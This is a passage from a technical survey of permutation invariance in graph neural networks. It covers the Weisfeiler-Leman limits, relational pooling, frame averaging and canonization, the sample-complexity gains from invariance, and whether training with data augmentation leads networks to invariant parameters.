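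Adding layers does not raise the limit and can make a network perform worse. Roth's dissertation attributes the loss of performance in deep message-passing networks to rank collapse, in which repeated rounds of message passing push the node vectors toward varying along only a few directions. In some networks, the vectors become nearly equal.

### Equivariant linear layers and matrix products

A second design alternates equivariant linear layers with a nonlinearity applied to each entry separately. Each of these linear layers maps matrices to matrices and has 15 coefficients. Reordering the graph's nodes reorders the layers' outputs in the same way, so a final invariant linear layer is used to make the network's output independent of node order.

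These networks also fail to distinguish the ring from the two triangles. Chen and colleagues proved that networks of this type cannot distinguish regular graphs of equal size and degree if their layers handle nothing larger than matrices. Layers can instead handle arrays with $k$ indices, which have one entry for every sequence of $k$ nodes. A graph on $v$ nodes then requires at least $v^k$ numbers. The networks can approximate every invariant function if $k$ may grow to $v(v-1)/2$. For 20 nodes, that means 190 indices and about $10^{247}$ entries.

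Matrix multiplication offers a cheaper way past the limit. It is equivariant because $P^{\top}P$ is the identity:

$$(PAP^{\top})(PBP^{\top})=P(AB)P^{\top}.$$

The diagonal entries of $A^3$ count the three-step walks that return to their starting node, and their sum is six times the number of triangles. The sum is 12 for the two triangles and 0 for the ring. Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Powerful Graph Networks*, proved that a simple network with matrix multiplication as its one added operation is as powerful as 3-WL, a version of the test that colours triples of nodes. But the network has to multiply full $v\times v$ matrices, even when the graph has few edges.

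Recent designs are meant to fall between message passing and 3-WL in their ability to distinguish graphs. *Message Passing on the Edge* (2025) uses a test that colours edges and shows its advantage on a pair of 16-node graphs. Every node in both graphs has six neighbours and lies in six triangles, so counting triangles at each node does not distinguish them. But in one graph every edge lies in two triangles, while the other has edges that lie in only one. The edge test distinguishes these graphs, and it never distinguishes a pair that 3-WL cannot.

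*Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) notes that adding each node's number of neighbours to its features does not raise the limit on which graphs a network can tell apart, because the Weisfeiler-Leman test that sets this limit already computes these numbers.

### Averaging over all orders

Relational pooling, the method of Murphy and colleagues, starts from any model $f$ that reads a numbered graph and averages its outputs:

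$$\bar f(A)=\frac{1}{v!}\sum_P f(PAP^{\top}).$$

As with averaged parameters, relabelling the graph only reorders the terms of the sum, so $\bar f$ is invariant. Averaging does not change a function that is already invariant. So if $f$ can approximate every function of the adjacency matrix, $\bar f$ can approximate every invariant function, and the Weisfeiler-Leman test does not limit which graphs it can distinguish.

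Computing the exact average requires evaluating $f$ on every labelled copy of the graph, because an unconstrained model's output on one copy does not determine its output on another. The four-node path needs 12 evaluations. A 20-node graph without symmetries needs $20!$, which would take about 77,000 years at a million evaluations per second.

Murphy and colleagues reduce the number of terms by giving the model only the first $k$ nodes of each ordering. For 20 nodes and $k=3$, that leaves $20\times19\times18=6{,}840$ terms, but models with smaller $k$ can represent fewer functions. Local relational pooling, which the survey *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes, averages over orderings of the nodes in the small subgraph around each node and then combines the results.

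A message-passing network can also serve as $f$, but it is already invariant, so averaging it would change nothing. Murphy and colleagues therefore give each node an identifier that depends on its position in the order. The network can then detect whether two neighbours of a node are linked to each other, as they are in the triangles but not in the ring. If the nodes already have features, fewer identifiers are enough. In a molecule with one carbon, two hydrogen and two oxygen atoms, the identifiers only need to distinguish atoms of the same element, so there are 4 assignments to average over instead of 120.

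They tested this on rings of 41 nodes with extra edges between nodes $R$ steps apart. Ten values of $R$ gave ten isomorphism classes, with 15 labelled copies of each. Every node has four neighbours, so plain GIN gave the same output for all the graphs and scored 10%, the same as guessing. With identifiers and randomly sampled orders, GIN averaged 37.6%, and individual results ranged from 10% to 53.3%. The identifiers made it possible in theory for the model to distinguish all ten classes, but it only partly learned to do so.

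### One random order per training step

To make training affordable, Murphy and colleagues draw one random order for each graph at each step. This costs no more than training $f$ on its own, but it minimizes a different loss. With squared error and a desired output $y$, the expected loss over a random order is

$$\frac{1}{v!}\sum_P\bigl(f(PAP^{\top})-y\bigr)^2=\bigl(\bar f(A)-y\bigr)^2+\mathrm{OV}_f(A).$$

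The first term on the right is the loss of the averaged model, and the second is the orbit variance of $f$. Suppose $f$ counts the edges at node 1 and the desired output for the four-node path is 1.5. The averaged model outputs exactly 1.5, but when training uses sampled orders, $f$ still has a loss of 1/4, its orbit variance. Training with sampled orders therefore favours models that are nearly invariant before averaging. Murphy and colleagues show that for any convex loss, the sampled objective is at least as large as the loss of the averaged model. The sampled objective is also the same as that of full data augmentation.

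Exact invariance is also lost, because the output after training depends on the order in which the graph's nodes are listed unless $f$ itself has become invariant. Averaging over $m$ random orders gives an unbiased estimate of the average over all orders, but the result varies from run to run, with variance $\mathrm{OV}_f(A)/m$.

### Canonical orders and frames

Let $c(A)$ be the standard member that canonization picks from the isomorphism class of $A$. Since $c(PAP^{\top})=c(A)$, the function $f(c(A))$ is invariant for any $f$, and computing it takes only one evaluation of the model. However, computing $c$ can be slow for general graphs.

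For molecules, standard chemistry software provides a canonical order. *Probabilistic Graph Circuits* (2025) makes a model of graph probabilities invariant by sorting each graph before it enters the model, and reports that random orders can harm performance. *Sparse Probabilistic Graph Circuits* (2025) takes the order from RDKit, a widely used chemistry package. *GraViti* (2026) trains on molecules in the canonical atom order of the public datasets, but can accept new molecules in any order because its encoder is invariant.

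Sorting nodes by a computed property gives a canonical order only if the method also handles ties. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) sorts nodes by their Weisfeiler-Leman colours and groups nodes of the same colour. In the six-node ring, all nodes have the same colour. If a program then breaks ties by the original node numbers, sorting leaves the order unchanged and the output still depends on the numbering.

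One remedy is to keep all the tied orders and average over them. Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021), in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design*, call such a set of orders a frame. A frame assigns to each graph a set $\mathcal F(A)$ of permutation matrices, with the condition that relabelling the graph by $Q$ multiplies every member by $Q$. The model averages $f(P^{\top}AP)$ over the members. For the relabelled graph, each term becomes

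$$f\bigl((QP)^{\top}QAQ^{\top}QP\bigr)=f(P^{\top}AP),$$

so the average is the same.

For the four-node path, we can take all the orders that put nodes with fewer edges first. The two end nodes can come in either order, and so can the two middle nodes, which gives 4 orders instead of 24. Reversing the path pairs up orders that give the same matrix, so the model needs only 2 evaluations. In the six-node ring every node has two edges, so all 720 orders remain, and they produce 60 different matrices. Puny and colleagues prove that a frame always has at least as many members as the graph has automorphisms. But members that differ by an automorphism give equal terms, so the model needs to evaluate only one member of each group of equal terms. Frame averaging also preserves the expressive power of the original model.

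*A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats frames as a form of canonization and uses this view to design better frames.

With real-valued inputs, sorting can make the output jump after a small change in the input. If a program sorts the points $(0,0)$ and $(0.01,5)$ by their first coordinate, moving the second point to $(-0.01,5)$ puts it first, and the model receives a very different list. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) proves that no canonization avoids such jumps for sets of two or more points in two or more dimensions. Among ordinary frames, only the full average over $n!$ orders keeps every continuous model continuous. If the weights of the orders may vary smoothly with the input, $(n-1)d$ orders are enough for $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions,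 or 57 for 20 points in three dimensions. This problem concerns graphs with real-valued weights or features, since edge vectors of zeros and ones do not allow small changes.

### Node features that weaken the guarantee

Many practical networks add information to the nodes, often random numbers, so that message passing can separate more graphs. Let $r$ hold one independent random number per node, all from the same distribution. Message passing satisfies $f(PAP^{\top},Pr)=f(A,r)$, and $Pr$ has the same distribution as $r$. Two labelled copies of a graph therefore have the same average output, but a single output changes with the draw, even for the same copy. Fixing the random seed does not restore invariance, because node 1 then always receives the same number, which becomes an identifier tied to the labelling.

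Eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian are another popular addition. The Laplacian is the matrix with each node's number of edges on the diagonal, minus the adjacency matrix. An eigenvector $z$ gives each node a number, which can serve as a rough position in the graph. But $-z$ is also a valid eigenvector, so $m$ eigenvectors allow $2^m$ choices of sign, and renumbering the nodes may change which one the software returns. Repeated eigenvalues allow more choices. For example, the ring of six nodes has eigenvalues 0, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 4. The eigenvectors for the eigenvalue 1 span a plane, and the software can return any two perpendicular unit vectors in it.

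A network can remove the sign ambiguity by processing $z$ and $-z$ in the same way and adding the results, or by using a rule to choose the sign. *Rethinking Diffusion Models with Symmetries through Canonicalization* (2026) sorts the atoms of a molecule by one eigenvector, with the sign that makes $\sum_i z_i^3$ positive. In the paper's experiments, this order worked better than simpler ones, such as sorting by atomic number. The rule cannot choose a sign if the sum is zero. This happens for the four-node path, where it is harmless because changing the sign only reverses the path. On the six-node ring, the repeated eigenvalue leaves the eigenvector itself undetermined.

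### What invariance saves in data

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, calculated exactly how much averaging improves a model. They assume that relabelling does not change the distribution of the inputs, that the true function is invariant, and that the measure of error is squared error. Replacing any model $f$ by its average $\bar f$ then lowers the expected test error by

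$$\mathbb E\bigl[(f(X)-\bar f(X))^2\bigr],$$

which is the orbit variance averaged over test graphs. The reason is that $f-\bar f$ averages to zero over every orbit, while the error of $\bar f$ is constant on each orbit, so the two are uncorrelated.

Averaging over a few random orders therefore captures most of the gain in accuracy. In expectation, $m$ orders give a fraction $1-1/m$ of it. Murphy and colleagues used 20 orders when testing on molecules, for which the expected fraction is 95%. Exact invariance still requires all $v!$ evaluations.

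For linear regression, Elesedy and Zaidi also computed the gain from the number of examples. The inputs are $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and least squares fits the weights to $n$ examples. For $n>d+1$, averaging the fitted model lowers the expected test error by

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\dim A}{n-d-1},$$

where $\dim A$ is the number of dimensions of parameter space that invariance removes. Consider 20-node graphs with Gaussian weights on all 190 possible edges. Invariance leaves one free parameter, so $\dim A=189$, and with 400 examples the gain is about $0.90\,\sigma^2$. That is all but 1/190 of the error that least squares adds to the unavoidable noise. If there are fewer examples than parameters, averaging can help even without noise.

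Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, obtained a result for nonlinear functions. Kernel ridge regression fits a smooth function to noisy data, with a penalty on roughness. They take inputs from a compact curved space of dimension $d$ and a true function with $s$ derivatives, where $s>d/2$. For a finite group $G$, the error of the invariant method beyond the noise is at most proportional to

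$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,|G|}\right)^{s/(s+d/2)}.$$

They also prove that no method can achieve a better rate. Graphs on $v$ nodes with bounded real weights fit this setting, and using invariance with $n$ of them gives the same error bound as using $n\times v!$ without it. For a fixed $n$, invariance lowers the bound by a factor smaller than $v!$. Five-node graphs have 120 relabellings and $d=25$, so for $s=25$ the exponent is 2/3 and the bound falls by a factor of $120^{2/3}$, or about 24.

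The $v!$ gain in sample efficiency applies only to large samples. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) found that, for invariant kernels on a sphere, the gain grows with the number of examples and approaches the size of the group only in the limit. An invariant network trained on a thousand 20-node graphs is therefore unlikely to perform as well as a network without built-in invariance trained on $1000\times20!$ graphs.

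### Invariant functions that gradient descent cannot learn

Gradient descent can fail to find the function even when fewer examples are needed to learn it. Kiani, Le and colleagues (2024) prove this in *On the hardness of learning under symmetries*, using the statistical query model. In this model, a learner doesn't see individual examples. It chooses a function and receives that function's average over the data, with an error of up to $\tau$. Gradient descent fits the model because a gradient is an average of this kind.

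Their main result for graphs uses random directed graphs on $v$ nodes, in which each entry of the adjacency matrix is 0 or 1 with equal probability. To define a target function, choose a set $S$ of numbers between 0 and $v$, count the nodes whose number of outgoing edges is in $S$, and report whether the count is even or odd. A second choice decides whether "even" means 0 or 1. All these functions are invariant, and a network with one message-passing layer, one further hidden layer and about $v^2$ parameters can compute any of them. But any statistical query learner that gets fewer than a quarter of the answers wrong, for every such target, needs at least

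$$\Omega\bigl(\tau^2\exp(v^{\Omega(1)})\bigr)$$

queries, where $v^{\Omega(1)}$ means at least some fixed positive power of $v$. Different choices of $S$ give nearly uncorrelated functions, so each answer rules out very few of them.

A similar bound holds when the number of nodes is fixed and each node has $d$ Gaussian features. The target is a graph network with one hidden layer, and the learner can only query the target's correlation with functions it chooses, which is enough to run gradient descent on squared error. The learner needs $2^{d^{\Omega(1)}}$ queries, or at least one extremely precise answer. Kiani and colleagues prove related bounds for some frame-averaged networks, so enforcing invariance in a different way does not remove the difficulty in general.

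These worst-case results cover families of functions that include deliberately difficult ones, so they do not imply that predicting a molecule's solubility is hard. But the difficulty does appear on small graphs. When Kiani and colleagues trained a graph network on 225 random graphs of 15 nodes, with a set $S$ of seven numbers, it failed to fit even the training data, although it had more parameters than it needed.

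Those 225 graphs contain ample information about the target. For each graph, one can count how many nodes have each possible number of outgoing edges. These counts and the correct answer give one linear equation modulo 2 in 17 unknown bits, with 16 bits for membership in $S$ and one for the meaning of "even". Gaussian elimination solves this system in a fraction of a second, but it uses individual examples, which a statistical query learner cannot access.

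## Proofs about training on every relabelling

Under full augmentation, renumbering the nodes does not change the loss, but the trained model's output may still depend on the numbering. Linear models trained with a convex loss usually become invariant. For networks with hidden layers, the theorems guarantee that training keeps invariant parameters invariant, but not that it moves other parameters towards invariance.

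### Linear models with a convex loss

A graph on three nodes has three possible edges, 12, 13 and 23. Suppose the only training example is the graph with the single edge 12, with edge vector (1, 0, 0) and desired output 1. A linear model $f_w(x)=w^{\top}x$ starts with all weights at zero and learns by gradient descent on the squared error. Only the first weight changes, because the others multiply zeros, and training ends at $w=(1,0,0)$. Exchanging the labels 2 and 3 turns the edge vector into (0, 1, 0), and the model outputs 0 for this copy of the same graph.

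If the training data contain all three labelled copies, the three weights receive equal updates. Training then ends at $w=(1,1,1)$, where the model counts the edges and is invariant.

An averaging argument generalizes the example. Let $R_{\rm aug}(\theta)$ be the fully augmented loss. Relabelling the weights of a linear model has the same effect as relabelling the data, and the data already include every relabelling, so $R_{\rm aug}(\theta^{g})=R_{\rm aug}(\theta)$. If the loss is also convex, its value at an average of several points is at most the average of its values at those points. Therefore

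$$R_{\rm aug}(\Pi\theta)\le\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}R_{\rm aug}(\theta^{g})=R_{\rm aug}(\theta),$$

where $\Pi\theta$ is the projection of $\theta$ onto the fixed subspace. Averaging a solution over the group cannot raise its loss. If the loss has a unique minimizer, that minimizer equals its own average and is invariant.

If there are many minimizers, some may depend on the numbering. For the four labelled copies of the four-node star, again with a desired output of 1, the loss is zero whenever the three weights at each node add up to 1. Weights of 1/3 on all six possible edges satisfy this, but so do weights of 1 on edges 12 and 34 and 0 on the rest. With the second choice, the model outputs 2 for the path with edges 12, 23 and 34, but 0 for the same path relabelled to have edges 13, 23 and 24.

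The starting weights determine which solution gradient descent reaches. Every update is a linear combination of the stars' edge vectors, so training never changes the part of the weights that is perpendicular to all of them. If all weights start at zero, training ends with 1/3 on every edge. If edge 12 starts at 1 and the others at 0, training ends with 2/3 on edges 12 and 34 and 1/6 on the other four. The model then outputs 3/2 on one copy of the path and 1/2 on the other, even though the loss is convex and the augmentation is complete.

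Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* that a linear model's best weights under full augmentation are invariant if the loss is strictly convex and the inputs span the whole input space. Their proof relies on the minimizer being unique, which requires the training graphs and their relabelled copies to span the space, not just the set of all possible graphs. The four stars span only four of the six dimensions, so some solutions can depend on the numbering. The three single-edge vectors span all three dimensions, so in that example training reaches (1, 1, 1) from any starting weights.

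Weight decay also removes the ambiguity. Its penalty is strictly convex and does not change when the weights are relabelled, so the penalized loss has a unique minimizer, which is invariant.

The argument also covers the minimum-norm solution, the shortest parameter vector that satisfies every training constraint. In a two-class problem with desired outputs $y=\pm1$, the constraints are $y\,w^{\top}x\ge1$. Under full augmentation, relabelling only permutes the constraints, so it turns the minimum-norm solution into a solution of the same length. These two solutions must be the same, because otherwise their midpoint would satisfy the constraints and be shorter. The minimum-norm solution is therefore invariant.

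### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them, so it computes $Wx$ with $W=W_L\cdots W_1$. If its narrowest layer has $r$ units, $W$ has rank at most $r$. Matrices of limited rank do not form a convex set, since the average of two rank-one matrices can have rank two, so the averaging argument seems not to apply.

The argument still works for invariant outputs. Relabelling the input by $Q$ replaces $W$ with $WQ$, and the average over all relabellings is $W\bar Q$, where $\bar Q$ is the average of the matrices $Q$. Multiplying $W$ by $\bar Q$ cannot raise its rank, so the averaged map satisfies the same rank limit. With a convex loss, it also does at least as well as $W$.

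Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, prove more for squared error. They show that training with full augmentation has the same global optimum as training a network constrained by design to be invariant. The two problems also have the same critical points, where no small permitted change of $W$ alters the loss to first order. All of these points are invariant, and all except the global optimum are saddles, from which some direction lowers the loss. The proof requires training inputs that span the input space, and the result on critical points also requires certain singular values to be distinct. They work with cyclic groups, in which repeating one transformation produces all the others, and explain how to extend the setup to groups with several generators, such as the group of relabellings.

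A third option is to add a term to the ordinary loss that penalizes non-invariance. The best $W$ then changes continuously with the strength of the penalty and approaches the constrained solution as the penalty grows, but at any finite strength it generally remains somewhat non-invariant.

Duan and Montúfar tested this on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, each in all four 90-degree rotations. They left out the digit 9, which looks like a rotated 6. A two-layer linear network with five hidden units started from ordinary, non-invariant weights. During augmented training, the non-invariant part of $W$ first grew and then shrank towards zero. Augmented and constrained training reached the same solution in about 500 passes through the data, but augmented training needed four times as many images and about four times as many parameters.

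For edge vectors, the theorem adds little to the convex case. An invariant linear map can use only the number of edges, so $W$ has rank at most one and the rank limit has no effect. In Duan and Montúfar's experiments with nonlinear activations, more expressive models had more difficulty learning invariance from data.

### A nonlinear model that fits every copy

The averaging argument fails even for a model that squares a single weighted sum, $f_w(x)=(w^{\top}x)^2$. Suppose we train it on all three copies of the single-edge graph with a target of 1. Its outputs on the copies are $w_1^2$, $w_2^2$ and $w_3^2$, so the loss is zero whenever each weight is 1 or $-1$. With small steps, gradient descent takes each weight to whichever of these values has the same sign as its starting value.

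If all three weights have the same sign, the model computes the square of the number of edges, which is invariant. If training ends at $(1,1,-1)$, the model outputs 4 for the graph with edges 12 and 13 but 0 for its relabelled copy with edges 12 and 23. When the starting signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, three runs in four end with a function that depends on the numbering, even though they have zero loss on every relabelling of the training graph. Averaging the weights $(1,1,-1)$ over all relabellings gives 1/3 for each weight and an output of 1/9 on the training graph, so averaging raises the loss in this example.

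Lyle and colleagues found a similar failure in ordinary fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits with 90-degree rotations. They measured how much the predictions varied across the four rotations of an image. During training, this variation fell on new digits but rose on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures in the same format. The networks had learned to treat rotations of a digit alike without becoming invariant to rotation in general.

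### The augmented loss as an average over parameters

Nordenfors and colleagues analyse deep nonlinear networks by moving the transformation from the data to the parameters. Let $R(A)$ be the ordinary training loss, the average of $\ell(\Phi_A(x),y)$ over the training examples. The augmented loss transforms each input and, if the outputs belong to nodes or edges, the desired output as well:

$$R_{\rm aug}(A)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\mathbb E\,\ell\bigl(\Phi_A(\rho_0(g)x),\,\rho_L(g)y\bigr).$$

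With equivariant nonlinearities, $\Phi_A(\rho_0(g)x)=\rho_L(g)\Phi_{A^{g}}(x)$, so each term becomes $\ell(\rho_L(g)\Phi_{A^{g}}(x),\rho_L(g)y)$. Suppose the loss does not change when prediction and desired output undergo the same transformation. For invariant outputs, this holds automatically, because $\rho_L(g)$ is the identity. The term is then $\ell(\Phi_{A^{g}}(x),y)$, and averaging over the data gives

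$$R_{\rm aug}(A)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}R(A^{g}).$$

Training on relabelled graphs therefore minimizes the ordinary loss averaged over relabelled copies of the network.

To get the gradient, write $A^{g}=T_gA$. The matrix $T_g$ only permutes the parameters, so its transpose is its inverse. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla R_{\rm aug}(A)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}T_g^{-1}\,\nabla R(T_gA).$$

If $A$ lies in the fixed subspace, then $T_gA=A$ for every $g$. The same vector $\nabla R(A)$ appears in every term, and the sum becomes its average over the group:

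$$\nabla R_{\rm aug}(A)=\Pi\,\nabla R(A).$$

Under full augmentation, this gradient lies in the fixed subspace, so gradient descent that starts in the subspace stays there. The same holds for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero.

A network constrained to the fixed subspace has the same gradient, $\Pi\nabla R(A)$, because its weights can change only along the part of $\nabla R(A)$ that lies in the subspace. Constrained and augmented training therefore follow the same path if they start from the same invariant point. They also have the same stationary points (points where the gradient is zero and training stops) in the subspace. The theorem does not cover stationary points outside the subspace, such as $(1,1,-1)$ for the squared sum.

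Standard random initialization almost never puts a network in the fixed subspace. Nordenfors and colleagues suggest starting augmented training with equivariant parameters, but for graphs this can be too restrictive. If a network that starts this way takes edge vectors as input and relabelling does not permute its hidden units, its output depends only on the number of edges throughout training, so it never learns to distinguish the four-node path from the four-node star. Using hidden units that are permuted along with the nodes or pairs of nodes avoids this particular limit.

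### Architectures with restricted weights

Many architectures allow only some weight matrices. Convolutional networks are one example, and pruned networks, which fix some weights at zero, are another. Let $\mathcal L$ be the set of permitted parameters and $\Pi_{\mathcal L}$ the projection onto it, or onto its directions if $\mathcal L$ does not pass through zero. Nordenfors and colleagues then need a compatibility condition,

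$$\Pi_{\mathcal L}\,\Pi=\Pi\,\Pi_{\mathcal L},$$

which means that restricting the weights and averaging them over the group can happen in either order. The condition holds if every transformation turns permitted parameters into permitted parameters. Fully connected, attention and message-passing layers satisfy it with the usual group actions.

Pruning can violate the condition. For example, pruning edge 23 in the three-node linear model fixes its weight at zero. Averaging $(w_1,w_2,w_3)$ and then pruning gives $(m,m,0)$, where $m$ is the mean of the three weights, whereas pruning first and then averaging gives three equal weights of $(w_1+w_2)/3$. The only invariant setting that pruning permits is $(0,0,0)$, so a constrained model would have to stay there. Augmented training on the three single-edge copies moves away from $(0,0,0)$ immediately and ends at $(1,1,0)$.

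Whether equal weights stay equal during training also depends on how the program stores them. If it stores half of the third weight and doubles that number before use, gradient descent on the stored numbers moves the third weight four times as fast as the others. Equal weights then become unequal, although the stationary points stay the same. Nordenfors and colleagues rule this out by requiring an orthonormal parametrization, in which distances between stored parameters equal distances between weight matrices.

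### Why the fixed subspace may not attract training

A real network is never exactly in the fixed subspace, so what happens to small deviations matters. Write the parameters as $X+Y$, with $X$ in the subspace and $Y$ perpendicular to it. Nordenfors and colleagues show that, when $Y$ is small, $X$ follows constrained training up to an error of order $\|Y\|^2$, while

$$\dot Y=-R_{\rm aug}''(X)\,Y+O(\|Y\|^2).$$

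Here $\dot Y$ is the rate of change of $Y$, and $R_{\rm aug}''$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures the curvature of the loss. Deviations shrink in directions where the loss curves upwards and grow where it curves downwards.

A constrained network can move only within the subspace, so downward curvature perpendicular to it has no effect. A point can therefore be a strict minimum for the constrained network and a saddle for the augmented one. But if an invariant point is a strict minimum under augmented training, with upward curvature in every direction, it is also a strict minimum under constrained training.

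The squared-sum model illustrates the difference if we add a second training graph. Let the desired output be 1 for the single edge and 0 for the triangle, and add the two augmented losses:

$$R_{\rm aug}(w)=(w_1+w_2+w_3)^4+\tfrac13\sum_{i=1}^3(w_i^2-1)^2.$$

With equal weights $a$, the loss is $81a^4+(a^2-1)^2$. The constrained model stops at the minimum, $a^2=1/82$, where the loss is about 0.99. But raising one weight slightly and lowering another by the same amount leaves the triangle's output unchanged and brings the single-edge outputs closer to 1 on average. The curvature in these directions is $4a^2-4/3$, or about $-1.28$, so any such deviation grows. The unconstrained model can lower its loss to about 0.16 with weights near 0.79, 0.79 and $-1.12$. These weights therefore have a lower augmented loss than any invariant ones, although the desired outputs are invariant.

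The conflict arises because a squared sum with equal weights cannot produce 1 for one edge and 0 for three. A larger invariant network could fit both graphs. Nordenfors and colleagues give a counterexample with an exponential output and note that either side of the debate over augmentation can use the result. A constraint makes more invariant points stable, which strengthens the preference for invariance. But some of those points are poor local minima that an augmented network could escape, though it is not guaranteed to return later to a better point in the subspace.

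### How far trained networks drift

To measure drift, Nordenfors and colleagues first trained convolutional networks on MNIST with a constraint that made them invariant to 90-degree rotations. After 250 passes through the data, they removed the constraint, continued with augmented data and recorded the distance of the layers from the fixed subspace. There were 30 networks in each of three configurations:

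- **Cross-shaped filters.** Rotation turns a cross into itself, so the compatibility condition holds.
- **Skewed filters.** The non-zero positions do not form a rotationally symmetric pattern, so the condition fails.
- **Cross-shaped filters with a non-orthonormal parametrization.** The condition holds, but the theorem does not guarantee preservation.

Full gradient descent computes each update from the whole dataset. After 50 such updates, networks with cross-shaped filters and an orthonormal parametrization were about $10^{-7}$ from the subspace. Networks in the other two configurations were much further away. These results match the theorem.

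Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small random batch. After 50 updates with batches of 100, the same cross-shaped networks were about $5\times10^{-3}$ from the subspace, and with further training the distance settled near $10^{-3}$ rather than zero. With batches of one image, the networks drifted far from the subspace. The three-node linear model shows how small batches can cause drift. At zero weights, an update from the copy (1, 0, 0) alone changes only the first weight, even though the average update over all three copies is invariant.

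Another experiment compared four groups of image transformations, using fully connected networks that started at random points in the fixed subspace and were trained with full gradient descent on 10,000 digits. Under augmentation, the networks left the subspace for every group but stayed closer to it than networks trained without augmentation. Exact preservation would have kept them in the subspace, so the drift presumably grew from small numerical or sampling errors. The drift was slower for groups whose fixed subspace made up a smaller fraction of the parameter space. That fraction was 25% for rotations and 0.13% for translations combined with rotations.

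For a linear layer between $20\times20$ adjacency matrices, the fixed subspace has about 0.009% as many dimensions as the parameter space. If the trend extended to graphs, networks would drift from the subspace slowly. But the largest group in this experiment had 784 members, whereas a 20-node graph has $20!$ relabellings. Both experiments also started networks in or near the fixed subspace, so they measure how quickly networks leave it but don't test whether networks with ordinary random weights approach it.

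### Adding a penalty

*Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* proves that a strong enough penalty makes the fixed subspace attract augmented training. The penalty is $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|Y\|^2$, where $\gamma$ sets its strength. It adds $-\gamma Y$ to the equation for $\dot Y$, and the proof then bounds the growth of the squared distance:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|Y\|^2\le-2\,(\gamma+\sigma-C\sqrt{\alpha})\,\|Y\|^2.$$

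The number $\sigma$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the augmented loss perpendicular to the subspace, and it may be negative. The term $C\sqrt\alpha$ covers higher-order effects and depends on the starting point. If $\gamma$ is large enough to make the bracket positive, the distance shrinks exponentially. The theorem assumes a non-negative loss with bounded third derivatives, and the required $\gamma$ grows with the starting distance.

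In the example with the single edge and the triangle, any $\gamma$ above 1.29 makes the invariant point with loss 0.99 stable. The penalty then keeps the model invariant, but the fit is poor.

The penalty is less reliable without augmentation. At a point in the subspace, the ordinary gradient usually has a component that points out of the subspace, and the penalty does not counteract this component because its own gradient is zero there. Full augmentation removes the component.

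An experiment on MNIST tested four penalty strengths $\gamma$. Small convolutional networks started with slightly perturbed invariant weights and trained in batches of ten, with or without random rotations as augmentation. With $\gamma=100$, both kinds of network stayed close to the subspace. With $\gamma=1$, the augmented networks stayed close and the unaugmented ones drifted considerably. With $\gamma=0.0001$, the augmented networks drifted too.

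### Conserved quantities

Training could also fail to reach invariance if it keeps some function of the parameters constant. For example, if a network computes $uvx$ from two weights $u$ and $v$, gradient flow keeps $u^2-v^2$ constant on any data. If a similar quantity were conserved only when the data is symmetric, it could limit how close training gets to the fixed subspace.

Gallev, Shahverdi and Flinth (2026), in *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks*, prove that data symmetry under a finite group generically adds no conserved quantities for losses such as the logistic and exponential loss. These losses are analytic, non-polynomial functions of the product of output and label. Each augmented gradient is a sum over the relabelled copies of an example. Because the loss's power series has infinitely many terms, combining enough augmented gradients recovers the contribution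 of each copy. Training on symmetric data can therefore move the parameters in all the directions that arbitrary data allow, so no additional quantity is conserved.

"Generically" excludes parameters at which the outputs for different relabellings are equal up to sign. An invariant network gives equal outputs for all relabellings, so the theorem is consistent with the preservation of the fixed subspace. The theorem is also about data with arbitrary real inputs, so it leaves open what happens when all inputs are edge vectors of zeros and ones.

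Squared error can behave differently. For a linear model on three-node graphs, the fully augmented squared error has the form

$$\alpha\,(w_1^2+w_2^2+w_3^2)+\beta\,(w_1+w_2+w_3)^2-2c\,(w_1+w_2+w_3)+\text{constant}.$$

The data determine $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $c$. Under gradient flow, every difference between two weights shrinks at the same rate, $2\alpha$, so the ratio $(w_1-w_2)/(w_2-w_3)$ never changes, although it generally would without the symmetry. Training on all six relabellings gives a loss that is unchanged by every rotation of the weights around the line $w_1=w_2=w_3$. Gallev and colleagues describe this effect for a wider family of networks, including polynomial ones. The conserved ratio does not prevent invariance here, because the differences go to zero whenever $\alpha>0$. A lack of extra conserved quantities also does not guarantee that training approaches invariance.

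### Averages over many networks

The average of many trained networks can be invariant even if no single network is. Gerken and Kessel proved a result of this kind in 2024 for ensembles of wide networks, where each network is trained from independent random starting weights. The formula for the augmented loss gives a short argument for any width.

Suppose relabelling does not change the distribution of the starting weights. This is true, for instance, if all the weights in a layer are independent draws from the same Gaussian distribution. The augmented loss is the same at $\theta$ and $\theta^{g}$, so gradient flow that starts at $\theta_0^{g}$ follows the relabelled version of the path from $\theta_0$. After any training time $t$, the parameters $\theta_t$ and $\theta_t^{g}$ therefore have the same distribution. For an invariant task, the average output on a relabelled graph is

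$$\mathbb E\,f_{\theta_t}(gx)=\mathbb E\,f_{\theta_t^{g}}(x)=\mathbb E\,f_{\theta_t}(x).$$

The expected output is invariant throughout training and on every graph, including graphs unlike the training data. The argument also works if training draws a new random relabelling for each graph at each step, because relabelling the whole sequence of draws gives an equally likely sequence.

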